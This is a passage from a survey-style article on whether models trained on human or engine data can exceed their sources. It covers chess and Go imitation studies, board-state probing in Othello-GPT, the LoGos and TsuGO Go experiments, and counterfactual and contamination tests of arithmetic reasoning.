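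Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model capped at 1,500 failed because the players in its data were too much alike. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the moves varied less as the cap rose. They say a 1,000-rated player resembles a noisy 1,500-rated player, but a 1,500-rated player is not just a noisy 2,000-rated one. This is plausible, though the measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely repeat. Another possible explanation is network size. None of the three models got much beyond 1,500, which may be roughly the limit for a network this small that can't see the board. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much larger general language model that also read only the moves, reached 1,755 against bots on Lichess.

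After about move 15, almost every game has reached a position that appears nowhere else in the data. The model has to estimate the players' "vote" in such a position by relating it to other positions, because it cannot count stored examples. So these results are evidence against pure recall, even though the model improves on the players by removing their errors. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments give no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised.

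### Combining what different players know

To combine the knowledge of all the players in its data, a model must do more than filter out their occasional slips. It must also find the right move when most of them don't know it. Suppose one player in ten knows the right move and the rest guess at random among 20 legal moves. The right move then has a probability of 14.5% and each of the others 4.5%, so a model sampled at low temperature plays the right move even though nine players in ten don't know it. But if four of those nine share the same bad habit, their move becomes much more probable than the right one, and the model plays it instead.

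A model can still learn what only a rare expert knows if experts supply more of the examples in the areas they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this "skill selection". Suppose nine of ten players make the same mistake in an opening and the tenth has studied it. If all ten play the opening equally often, the model learns the mistake. If the specialist plays it 20 times as often as each of the others, the specialist supplies 20 of every 29 examples, so the right move is the most common one and the model learns it.

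For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can beat both in this way only if

E[(r(a) − r(b)) · (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r is how well each expert handles an input, g is the share of examples at that input that come from each, and E averages over the test. In words, the better-informed expert must tend to be the more frequent one. The rule in the earlier proof, that every player is equally likely to have supplied an example, excludes exactly this case.

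They tested the idea with language models, using facts about fictional people and places that the models could not already know. Each simulated expert wrote paragraphs that got some facts right and others wrong. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, a model fine-tuned on their writing answered over 80% correctly at low temperature. In another experiment, where each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts. It did better the more each expert kept to subjects it knew.

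Combining two experts' knowledge was much harder. These questions required two linked facts, and no expert knew both. A model that had learned nearly all of the separate facts answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%. Having the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because each half of the question then had an answer that some expert knew.

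A model trained by imitation can pool knowledge much more easily than it can combine it. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call "skill discovery", where nobody in the data has the skill. Pooling players' choices cannot produce a move that none of them considers. AlphaGo Zero's previously unknown corner variation is an example of skill discovery.

### What this implies for Go

Programmers trained Go networks on human games well before AlphaGo. *Learning to Play* (2026) traces this work from Enderton's Golem to Facebook's Darkforest. Golem used neural networks to order the moves in its search and discard some of them. AlphaGo's own human-move network, without search, rated almost 1,400 points below the European champion, Fan Hui. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network had learned from amateurs' games. Nobody appears to have repeated the chess experiment in Go by training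 a model only on games by players up to a set rank and then measuring its rating.

Voting does work in Go. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which varied teams of Go programs outplayed both single programs and teams of identical ones. It is unclear whether the best human players differ enough in their mistakes for voting to help.

Facebook AI (2019) trained ELF OpenGo, a Go program modelled on AlphaZero. Less than 10% of the way through training, the program stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves, but it continued to get stronger. It eventually won 60% of its games against an earlier prototype that had beaten four leading professionals 20–0. The later improvement must have come from something other than playing more like a professional. Facebook AI concluded that even the best professionals often choose suboptimal moves.

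Some of those moves are individual mistakes, which a model could average out. Others must be shared, because professionals study the same standard sequences and learn from one another. The model in the thought experiment might therefore play more consistently than any professional and still keep the habits that AlphaGo Zero abandoned. That is close to what the sceptical participant expected, but it is a guess until someone trains the model.

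Imitation also misses some of what strong players do. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network that predicts human chess moves for players of a given rating. Maia-3 is accurate for most ratings but less accurate for elite players. Carlson took the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate them, and trained a small second network to revise the probabilities using those evaluations. This reduced the prediction loss by 4% for players rated 2,800–2,900, 12% for 2,900–3,000, and 22% above 3,000. Comparisons on identical data suggest that the improvement came from Stockfish's evaluations rather than the extra training.

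Maia-3's 16 candidate moves almost always included the one the player chose, even for players rated above 3,000. Its ranking of those moves was less reliable, apparently because the strongest players calculate and reject moves that look natural. Carlson found the same pattern in Go with KataGo's human-imitation network, which predicts moves for players of a chosen strength and era. These experiments measure how well a model predicts people's moves, not how strongly it plays. But they suggest that a network trained on grandmasters' moves may learn which moves grandmasters consider without learning all of the calculation they use to choose between them.

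### Chess without search, learned from an engine

A network can learn to predict the results of a good deal of calculation if it is trained on those results. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a model that plays chess at grandmaster level without search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). People sometimes cite the paper, earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, as proof that imitation can surpass humans.

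The researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in every position, spending up to 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken about 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates rather than the players' moves. To play, the program ran the transformer on each legal move and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

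The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so recall cannot explain these results. The network must have learned to approximate the judgements that Stockfish makes by searching.

The positions in this experiment came from human games, but Stockfish, a superhuman engine, evaluated them, so the relevant comparison is between the model and Stockfish. In a tournament among chess programs, Ruoss and colleagues rated the transformer at 2,299 and Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, at 2,711. Under the Elo formula, Stockfish would be expected to score about 91% of the points against the transformer. (The transformer's rating of 2,895 comes from games against people and belongs to a different pool.) The transformer beat most humans by imitating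 an engine much stronger than they are, but it did not match that engine. Stockfish's evaluations stayed fixed throughout training, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search targets improved along with its network.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a Go dataset built the same way. The positions come from strong amateurs' games up to 2015, but the labels are KataGo's preferred moves, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about imitating humans. Recalling stored examples is nearly useless in the middle of a Go game. In this dataset, copying the move from the most similar training position matches KataGo's choice only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.35% for a random legal move.

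### What the models learn about the board

If a model that reads only moves can respond sensibly to a new position, it may be keeping track of the board internally. The best-known test of this used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which each new disc flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. One move can change many squares, so it takes some work to figure out the board from a list of moves.

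Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. They gave it no board or rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. They also tried choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it from the training data. The model still almost always predicted legal moves, which is hard to explain by memorization, since a quarter of the possible games were missing from its training data.

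The researchers used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. These small, separate networks took the model's internal activity as input and tried to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They succeeded on games they had not seen, so the activity contains information about the board, but the model might not use it.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activity until the probe's output showed a different board, such as one with a disc flipped from black to white. The model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board. So the internal board, or something closely tied to it, helped determine the next move. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the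 opponent, instead of as black or white.

Researchers have found similar evidence in chess. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) lists two studies, from 2022 and 2024, that trained language models on chess games and concluded that they had learned to represent the board. The second, by Adam Karvonen, also found that his model estimated the players' skill, which helps predict their next moves. Pushing the model's internal activity towards "skilled" raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

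Karvonen's result gives some support to the idea that a model has more skill than it normally shows. A model that predicts human games has to imitate bad players as well as good ones, and a small adjustment can make it imitate the good ones. But the largest gains came in games that opened with random moves, which would lead the model to predict weak play. The adjustment recovered skill the model had already learned from its data and did not make it better than the best players in that data.

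### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has learned the rules of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Connect-4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and a column accepts discs until it is full. If the columns were 1,000 discs high, a model that always picked a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

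Two positions may allow the same next moves and still differ. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, and the first column has 10 discs in one position and 11 in another, only a run of 990 more discs into that column distinguishes them, because it fits in the first case and overflows in the second. Vafa and colleagues built their tests on such distinguishing sequences. When two histories lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. When they lead to different positions, and a continuation is legal in only one of them, the model should allow it there and reject it in the other.

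They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The transformers chose a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes suggested that the models kept track of the taxi's location. But on the new tests, the transformers often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's directions contained streets with impossible orientations and roads that passed over others. Navigation failed when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours.

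Vafa and colleagues also found incoherence in models trained on Othello and logic puzzles. An Othello model trained on random legal games did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games. Strong players' games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so a model trained on them can be wrong about the rest.

The tests have a weakness too, because their scores depend partly on how much probability counts as allowing a move. A language model gives every continuation at least a tiny probability, so someone must choose that threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a test for chess that needs no threshold, which searches for legal sequences of moves that lead a model into an error. It also warns that successful probes can make a model's picture of the board look sounder than it is.

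The two sets of findings are compatible, because a model can track the board well enough for a probe to read it and for an intervention to change the model's next move, yet still get some positions wrong. The same 2026 paper cites work from 2024 that found Othello-GPT uses many separate rules, each suited to particular patterns of moves and discs, where a programmer would have written one rule for flipping discs. These rules go beyond recall but fall short of a general procedure, a limitation that resembles KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

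A Go model trained only on human games would probably have similar gaps in positions that people rarely reach. These gaps would matter more as the model improved, because making better moves than the humans in its data would keep leading it into positions those humans had never played.

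## General language models tested and trained on Go

The models in the previous section learned almost entirely from game records. General language models learn from text on almost every subject, including the rules of Go, and the leading ones then usually go through RL on mathematics and programming. Go is a good test of how well that training generalizes, because its rules fit on a page but people have written much less about it than about mathematics or code. A model with a general method for looking ahead could work out from the rules where each move leads, while one that needs familiar examples would run short of them soon after the opening.

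### General models without Go training

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, tested language models on 1,000 Go positions from games by players of many levels. The prompt listed the moves so far, in a form like "1.X-Q16 2.O-D16", and the model had to give the next one. An answer counted as correct if it was among the up to ten candidate moves that the self-play program KataGo had listed for that position.

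| Player | Moves among KataGo's candidates |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, a base model | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Program imitating 18-kyu players | 67.4% |
| Program imitating 1-dan players | 79.7% |
| Program imitating 9-dan players | 87.8% |
| LoGos, a language model trained on Go | 88.6% |

Kyu ranks run from 18 for beginners down to 1, and dan ranks continue from 1 up to 9. The imitation program is KataGo's human-imitation network from the previous section, set to play at each rank.

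With about 250 legal moves, a random move would match one of ten candidates about 4% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better, so it had learned something about where stones usually go. But the imitation of a beginner matched about twice as often as Claude did.

Skill at mathematics did not obviously help with Go. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.7%, o1-mini 56.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30.0%, the reverse of their order in Go. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would not expect this result if practice at mathematical reasoning carried over strongly to Go.

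### How LoGos learned the game

Ma and colleagues then trained a language model to play. They began with Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected more than 5 million games by professionals and strong amateurs, took over 10 million positions from them, and had KataGo analyse each one.
2. A template turned each analysis into text. The text states whose turn it is, tries several moves with their likely continuations and chances of winning, picks the best, and gives the answer in a fixed format.
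3. They mixed this text with 100,000 human comments on Go positions and with long worked solutions in mathematics, code and other subjects, and fine-tuned the base models on the mixture.
4. In the RL stage, the model wrote 16 reasoned answers for each position, and a program scored them against KataGo's analysis.

The reward was 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for its second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of its top ten. The program deducted a little for a poor estimate of the chance of winning and for a move much worse than the best one. A well-formed answer outside the top ten earned 0.1, and a badly formed one earned nothing.

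After fine-tuning, the models matched KataGo's candidates 60–70% of the time, about as often as the imitation of a beginner did. RL raised the match rate to 88.1% for the smaller model and 88.6% for the larger. After RL, the models also no longer followed the template. They discussed the position in free prose, weighed alternatives and summed up, much like the worked solutions in mathematics.

### What carried over from mathematics and code

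Ma and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by leaving some out. They first skipped the fine-tuning on Go and applied RL directly to models that already followed instructions or wrote long chains of thought. These models improved but never reached the 67.4% achieved by imitating beginners. Those that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs ended up below the ordinary instruction-following models. This fits Kambhampati and colleagues' point that RL depends on what the model already tries. RL reinforces successful attempts, so a model that rarely tries a good move has little to learn from.

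In another experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the 10 million positions but replaced the template with the best move alone. The smaller model stayed below 50% even after RL, compared with 88% using the template. They conclude that the data must be well structured and fairly close to natural language. That may be right, but the change also removed KataGo's continuations and winning chances, so the model had less information as well as a less natural format. AlphaGo's first network did learn from bare moves, although it took the board as input and had a design suited to grids.

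These results suggest that a way of writing out reasoning can carry over from mathematics to Go, but the knowledge needed to reason well about Go does not. The style was still useful because RL could then improve how the model used what it had learned from KataGo. In the other direction, adding 10 million Go examples to the fine-tuning barely changed mathematics scores.

LoGos is weak evidence that human text can produce expert play, because although the positions came from human games, the judgements about them came from an engine that had learned mainly by self-play, as in the chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues. Even in the RL stage, LoGos answered questions about fixed positions and was rewarded for agreeing with KataGo. It never played a game to the end, so it would have received almost no reward for a move better than any on KataGo's list.

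### Matching candidate moves and winning games

Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as comparable to professional players, mainly because it scored 88.6%, against 87.8% for the program imitating 9-dan players. That difference is too small to mean much, because on 1,000 positions chance alone can easily move either score by two points. The comparison also favours LoGos, because it was rewarded for naming KataGo's candidates, while the imitation program had learned to predict people's moves.

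A player with a high score can still lose. Someone who makes 75 moves in a game and matches 88.6% of the time makes about eight or nine moves outside KataGo's list. Some of these may be nearly as good as the listed moves, and one may lose the game, but the score counts them equally. Ma and colleagues had several models play each other to check the measure, and the resulting Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the scores. The measure is therefore a good guide to large differences in strength, but not necessarily to small ones among the strongest models.

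In one game, LoGos played Golaxy-GiantElephant, a Go program of about mid-level professional strength, and was well ahead for the first 160 moves. It then made several mistakes within 40 moves and lost. One mistake was answering the opponent's last stone locally when a move elsewhere on the board was worth more.

LoGos generally became less accurate as games grew longer, partly because it had to work out the current position from a long list of moves. When Ma and colleagues retrained the model with a 19-by-19 grid of numbers added to each prompt, it stayed accurate beyond move 200. The general models in the table probably had the same difficulty, so their scores reflect trouble tracking the board as well as poor judgement of moves.

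More than twenty amateur players also checked 226 of LoGos's answers and judged 218 of the moves correct. Of these, 121 came with a correct explanation, 37 with a wrong one and 60 with one too vague to judge. In one case LoGos chose a good move at D17 but called it a "star point", one of the marked points on the board. The star point was next to it, at D16. The reward did not depend on the explanations, so it is not surprising that they were less reliable than the moves. They are also poor evidence of how the model chose its moves.

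### Life-and-death problems

Choosing a sensible move in an open position can depend largely on a feel for shape. Life-and-death problems, called tsumego in Japanese, require more exact calculation. The solver must find the move that saves or kills a group in a local fight, even against the opponent's best replies.

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on 600 such problems. The easy problems suit players of 15 to 11 kyu and typically take about three moves to solve, while the hard ones suit strong amateurs of 5 to 6 dan and typically take about twelve. Models received the position as coordinates, a grid or an image, so they did not have to reconstruct it from a game record. The researchers scored only the first move, which models chose from four options in one condition and had to find themselves in the other.

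| Player | Easy, four choices | Easy, open | Hard, four choices | Hard, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 27.8% | 34.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 32.3% | 17.0% | 33.7% | 5.3% |
| Search without a trained network | 33.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% |
| KataGo | 97.0% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.0% to 19.0% when the problems were harder and the four answer choices were removed. The difficulty accounts for more of the drop than the loss of the choices. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so every language model was close to guessing on the hard multiple-choice problems. Gemini's 19.0% without choices is more impressive than those scores, since a blind guess there would almost never be right.

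Bai and colleagues write that even the leading models are far behind KataGo, which is true of the hard problems, but Gemini beat KataGo on the easy open ones. This is probably because KataGo could play anywhere on a mostly empty board and sometimes chose a bigger move away from the local fight. Its scores on the open problems therefore probably understate how well it reads local fights.

To study how the models searched, Bai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn each written chain of thought into a tree of the moves and replies it considered. Two human experts checked 300 of these trees and found 96% of them good enough to compute the measures. The main measure, search efficiency, is

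S = 100 × [0.5(1 − w) + 0.3f + 0.2(1 − r)]

Here w is the share of the tree spent on wrong first moves. The variable f is 1 if the model explored the correct first move before any other, and 0 otherwise. The variable r measures how late the correct move appeared. It is the move's place in the order, minus one, divided by the number of first moves considered, or 1 if the move never appeared.

A model that considers four first moves, reaches the correct one second, and gives it 6 of the tree's 20 steps has w = 0.7, f = 0 and r = 0.25, so S = 30. A model that went through four options in random order, with equal attention to each, would average 32.5. With four choices, every language model scored between 30 and 40 at every difficulty, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 47.3 on the easy problems. KataGo scored 96.9 on the easy problems. By this measure, most language models' reasoning was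 not much better directed than going through the options at random.

Search efficiency correlates closely with accuracy, partly because its formula rewards attention to the correct answer. The measure cannot distinguish good search from recall, since a model that remembered the answer and then wrote a justification for it would score close to 100. Gemini's figures are also based on summaries of its reasoning, because Google does not show the full text.

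The models may have recalled some answers, since the problems come from public material and classical collections. As a control, Bai and colleagues rotated boards, mirrored them or swapped the colours, none of which affects the solution. Average accuracy was 26.7% on the original boards and between 28.9% and 40.0% on the altered ones. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because each model saw only 10 problems and had to answer with a single letter. With four options, 26.7% is barely better than chance, so the models had hardly any memorised advantage to lose. After a 180-degree rotation, they chose the move equivalent to their original answer only 60% of the time.

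Bai and colleagues also read failed attempts. Many models never considered the correct move, or considered it only briefly. Others lost track of where the stones were, or assumed that the opponent would reply weakly.

They also tried LoGos on one problem. It recommended a move in another part of the board and discussed the game as a whole, without addressing the group in danger. This is weak evidence, since it is one trial of a model trained on a different kind of question, but it suggests that learning to pick good moves in ordinary games doesn't necessarily teach a model to solve a local problem.

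### Recognising atari and sente

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested more basic Go knowledge. A move gives atari if it leaves an enemy group with a single liberty, so that the player could capture it on their next move. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it, which lets the player keep the initiative. Atari is often sente, but not when the threatened stones are worth less than a move elsewhere.

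Chen and colleagues further fine-tuned the smaller LoGos model on English commentary, labels for Go terms and KataGo's estimates of the chance of winning. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. A certain move gives atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second, because the relocated stone leaves the threatened group with an extra liberty.

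The model called the move atari in 72.7% of the first positions and in 59.6% of the second. It labelled both correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, whereas tossing a coin for each would give 25%. It correctly rejected the term for a different move in both positions of 91.8% of pairs, so it was not simply calling everything atari. It seems to have learned what atari usually looks like without reliably counting liberties. Its accuracy at recognising real atari also fell with group size, from 69.8% for two stones to 58.0% for five or more.

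The mistake was associated with worse choices of move. In the second positions, playing the false atari left the player with a 4.6% chance of winning on average, compared with 48.6% for the best alternative. The model's estimates clearly favoured one of these two moves in only 8.7% of cases, and in those cases it chose the better move 19.5% of the time. In 500 other positions, where the atari was real but not sente, the model was right 46.7% of the time when it had a clear preference.

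A player who counts liberties would notice the relocated stone whatever the group's shape. The failure resembles KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones but occurs in much more ordinary positions. However, this result comes from one fine-tuned model, and the extra training may have taught the terms poorly. We can't infer from it how well a large general model would do.

### Scarce Go text or weak search

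General models may play Go badly because their training data includes too little about it, or because they are poor at searching through moves and replies in any game. Chess helps to separate these explanations because people have published and annotated a huge number of chess games. If scarce text were the whole problem, models should play chess well.

*Game Arena*, by Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), reports full chess games between models available in February 2026. The models saw the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and they lost if they made four illegal attempts in a row. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game, so it could follow the rules through a whole game almost without error. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, mostly in the later stages. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) points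 out that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, mentioned earlier, played decent chess by predicting the next move without reasoning in words. Training on a large supply of game records can evidently produce decent play without any written search.

Language models propose illegal chess moves much more often in unfamiliar positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on common opening positions, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces placed at random. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the opening positions, 8.2% of the second set and 51.6% of the random boards. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The rules are the same in all three sets, so a model that applied them as a general procedure should not have such different error rates.

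Those models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the test mostly measured first guesses. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason for longer, its average loss per move on the random boards fell by 65%, but was still about three pawns, compared with about an eighth of a pawn in the opening positions. Some of that gap reflects how hard the positions are, because a strong self-play engine's losses also varied more than tenfold between the sets. But the result shows that plentiful text about a game isn't enough to make a model's play robust.

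Giving models time to think didn't remove the difficulty either. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 computer-generated positions that appear in no other source, and models may write up to a million tokens on each. In December 2025 the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five experienced human players, rated between 1,700 and 2,400, solved between 40% and 75% of a slightly harder sample.

The LoGos results suggest that general models choose poor moves in ordinary Go positions mainly because they were trained on too little Go data. Training on millions of annotated positions raised one model's accuracy from almost zero to nearly 90%, while RL without them did not bring other models up to beginner level. Scarce data explains the atari errors less convincingly, because they occurred after all that training and concern a rule that can be stated in one sentence. The chess results also suggest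 that models are weak at applying known rules and calculating exactly in unfamiliar positions.

The TsuGO results fit both explanations, because good search depends on knowledge. With 200 simulations per problem for each, search without a trained network solved 1% of the hard open problems, while KataGo solved 43%. KataGo used its network to choose which moves to examine, as AlphaGo had done with its policy network. A language model that has not learned which moves are plausible will therefore waste its reasoning on bad ones, even if it can follow a line of play well. A more decisive experiment would first give a model ample Go knowledge, then train it by RL on life-and-death problems and test it on unfamiliar shapes.

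Both explanations may also apply less to newer systems. None of the language models in these Go tests came out in the second half of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, whose games came without instructions, suggests that a model can now learn some unfamiliar games well without a large literature about them. But those games are much simpler to search than Go, so the result does not show how well such a model would read a difficult life-and-death problem.

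## Familiar problems in unfamiliar form

A poor result in Go may show only that a model knows little about Go. Researchers can avoid this by starting with a task the model already does well, such as adding two numbers, and changing it so that remembered answers no longer help. They change the problem's surface (names, numbers or alphabet) or one of its rules, keep the logic otherwise the same, and compare accuracy before and after. A model that works out its answers should do about as well on both versions if the new one is no harder. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether the new version is harder.

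### Addition in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the conditions people normally take for granted. A "counterfactual" version keeps f and changes w. For addition, w is the number base.

In base nine, 46 + 28 is 75. The right-hand column adds up to fourteen, which is one nine and five, so we write 5 and carry 1. The left-hand column is then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Someone who added in base ten would write 74. Only sums with a carry reveal this mistake, since a sum without one, such as 23 + 45 = 68, has the same answer in both bases.

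Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each base. They also asked it for the number after a given one, to check whether it understood what the base meant.

| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
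| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually understood base nine but still got most of the sums wrong, so misreading the instruction explains only a small part of the gap. Recall of stored sums can't explain everything either, because 16 worked examples raised its accuracy to 88.4%. The model could evidently carry at nine, but it did so reliably only with worked examples in the prompt.

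When they answered directly, all four models in the study did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in bases nine and eleven, which hardly anyone uses. Difficulty could be part of the reason, because sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than in base ten, and base eleven has an extra digit to handle. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 did much better in base eight than in base nine, since base eight is further from ten.

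Another task offers an even closer comparison. GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of objects from descriptions that used compass directions, and it was right 98% of the time on an ordinary map. Swapping north and south reduced this to 71%, while swapping east and west reduced it to 23%. The two swaps are equally hard in principle, but some plotting software already draws its vertical axis upside down. (An early Claude model showed the opposite pattern, so familiarity with plotting software is not the whole story.)

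Results for longer sums are harder to interpret. From two digits to four, GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base ten and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base nine. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower fall in base ten to memorisation, but the accuracy of a reliable procedure would also fall slowly. If every column had the same independent chance of being right, four-digit accuracy would be the square of two-digit accuracy, so we would expect 96% in base ten and 15% in base nine. Accuracy in base nine is almost exactly as expected, while accuracy in base ten is lower, as it would be if GPT-4 had memorised many of the 8,100 possible two-digit sums. But accuracy in bases eleven and sixteen falls even further below what we would expect, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised sums in those bases.

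The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 predicted the output of short Python programs correctly 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% when the language counted list positions from one instead of zero. Its accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. The models usually stayed above chance, and those that did better on the original tasks usually did better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model.

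### School arithmetic with new numbers

A milder test keeps the same rules and uses new problems of the same type. In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems for schoolchildren. By 2024, the best models solved over 95% of its test questions. Because the questions were online, many people suspected that the models had been trained on them.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. They took more care than most researchers to match the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems and 4.36 of the new ones. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Two older models whose training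 data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst models lost about 8% on the new problems, and the leading ones lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. Yet Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so partial memorisation had inflated its score but was not the main source of it.

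Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) were much more sceptical in *GSM-Symbolic*. They suggested that language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce steps from their training data. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, though GPT-4o's score hardly dropped. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

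Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Lowering the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. Accuracy fell faster with each addition, which they took as a sign of pattern matching. But the additions also introduce harder steps, such as a discount that depends on the total.

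The basic drop has since become less certain. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in about half of the eight models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

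A real change can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 original questions. But the number of models that declined is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have easy numbers, all the models would have appeared to decline together.

The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* is that adding an irrelevant remark to a math problem can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced one small model's accuracy by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's from about 95% to 63%.

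A schoolchild might also wonder whether the small kiwis in a maths problem matter, since the problem mentions them. In tests in March 2026, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all lost accuracy on problems with newly generated remarks. GPT-5.5 then removed every question in which the remark could reasonably affect the answer. On the 117 of 945 questions that remained, the three models lost between zero and two percentage points. The sample is small, and a second model disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of the borderline cases, although the questions it selected gave the same result. GPT-4o was one of the models originally tested, so ambiguous questions probably caused much of its earlier drop.

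### What a drop in accuracy can mean

A simple calculation shows why these results are hard to interpret. Suppose a model recalls the answers to a share m of the original questions and works out the rest with accuracy r. After the change, recall is useless and it works out every question with accuracy r′. Its score falls from m + (1 − m)r to r′, so

drop = m(1 − r) + (r − r′)

The first term comes from recall and the second from added difficulty.

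| Questions recalled | Accuracy when working out originals | Accuracy when working out changed versions | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 0% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 97.5% | 95% |

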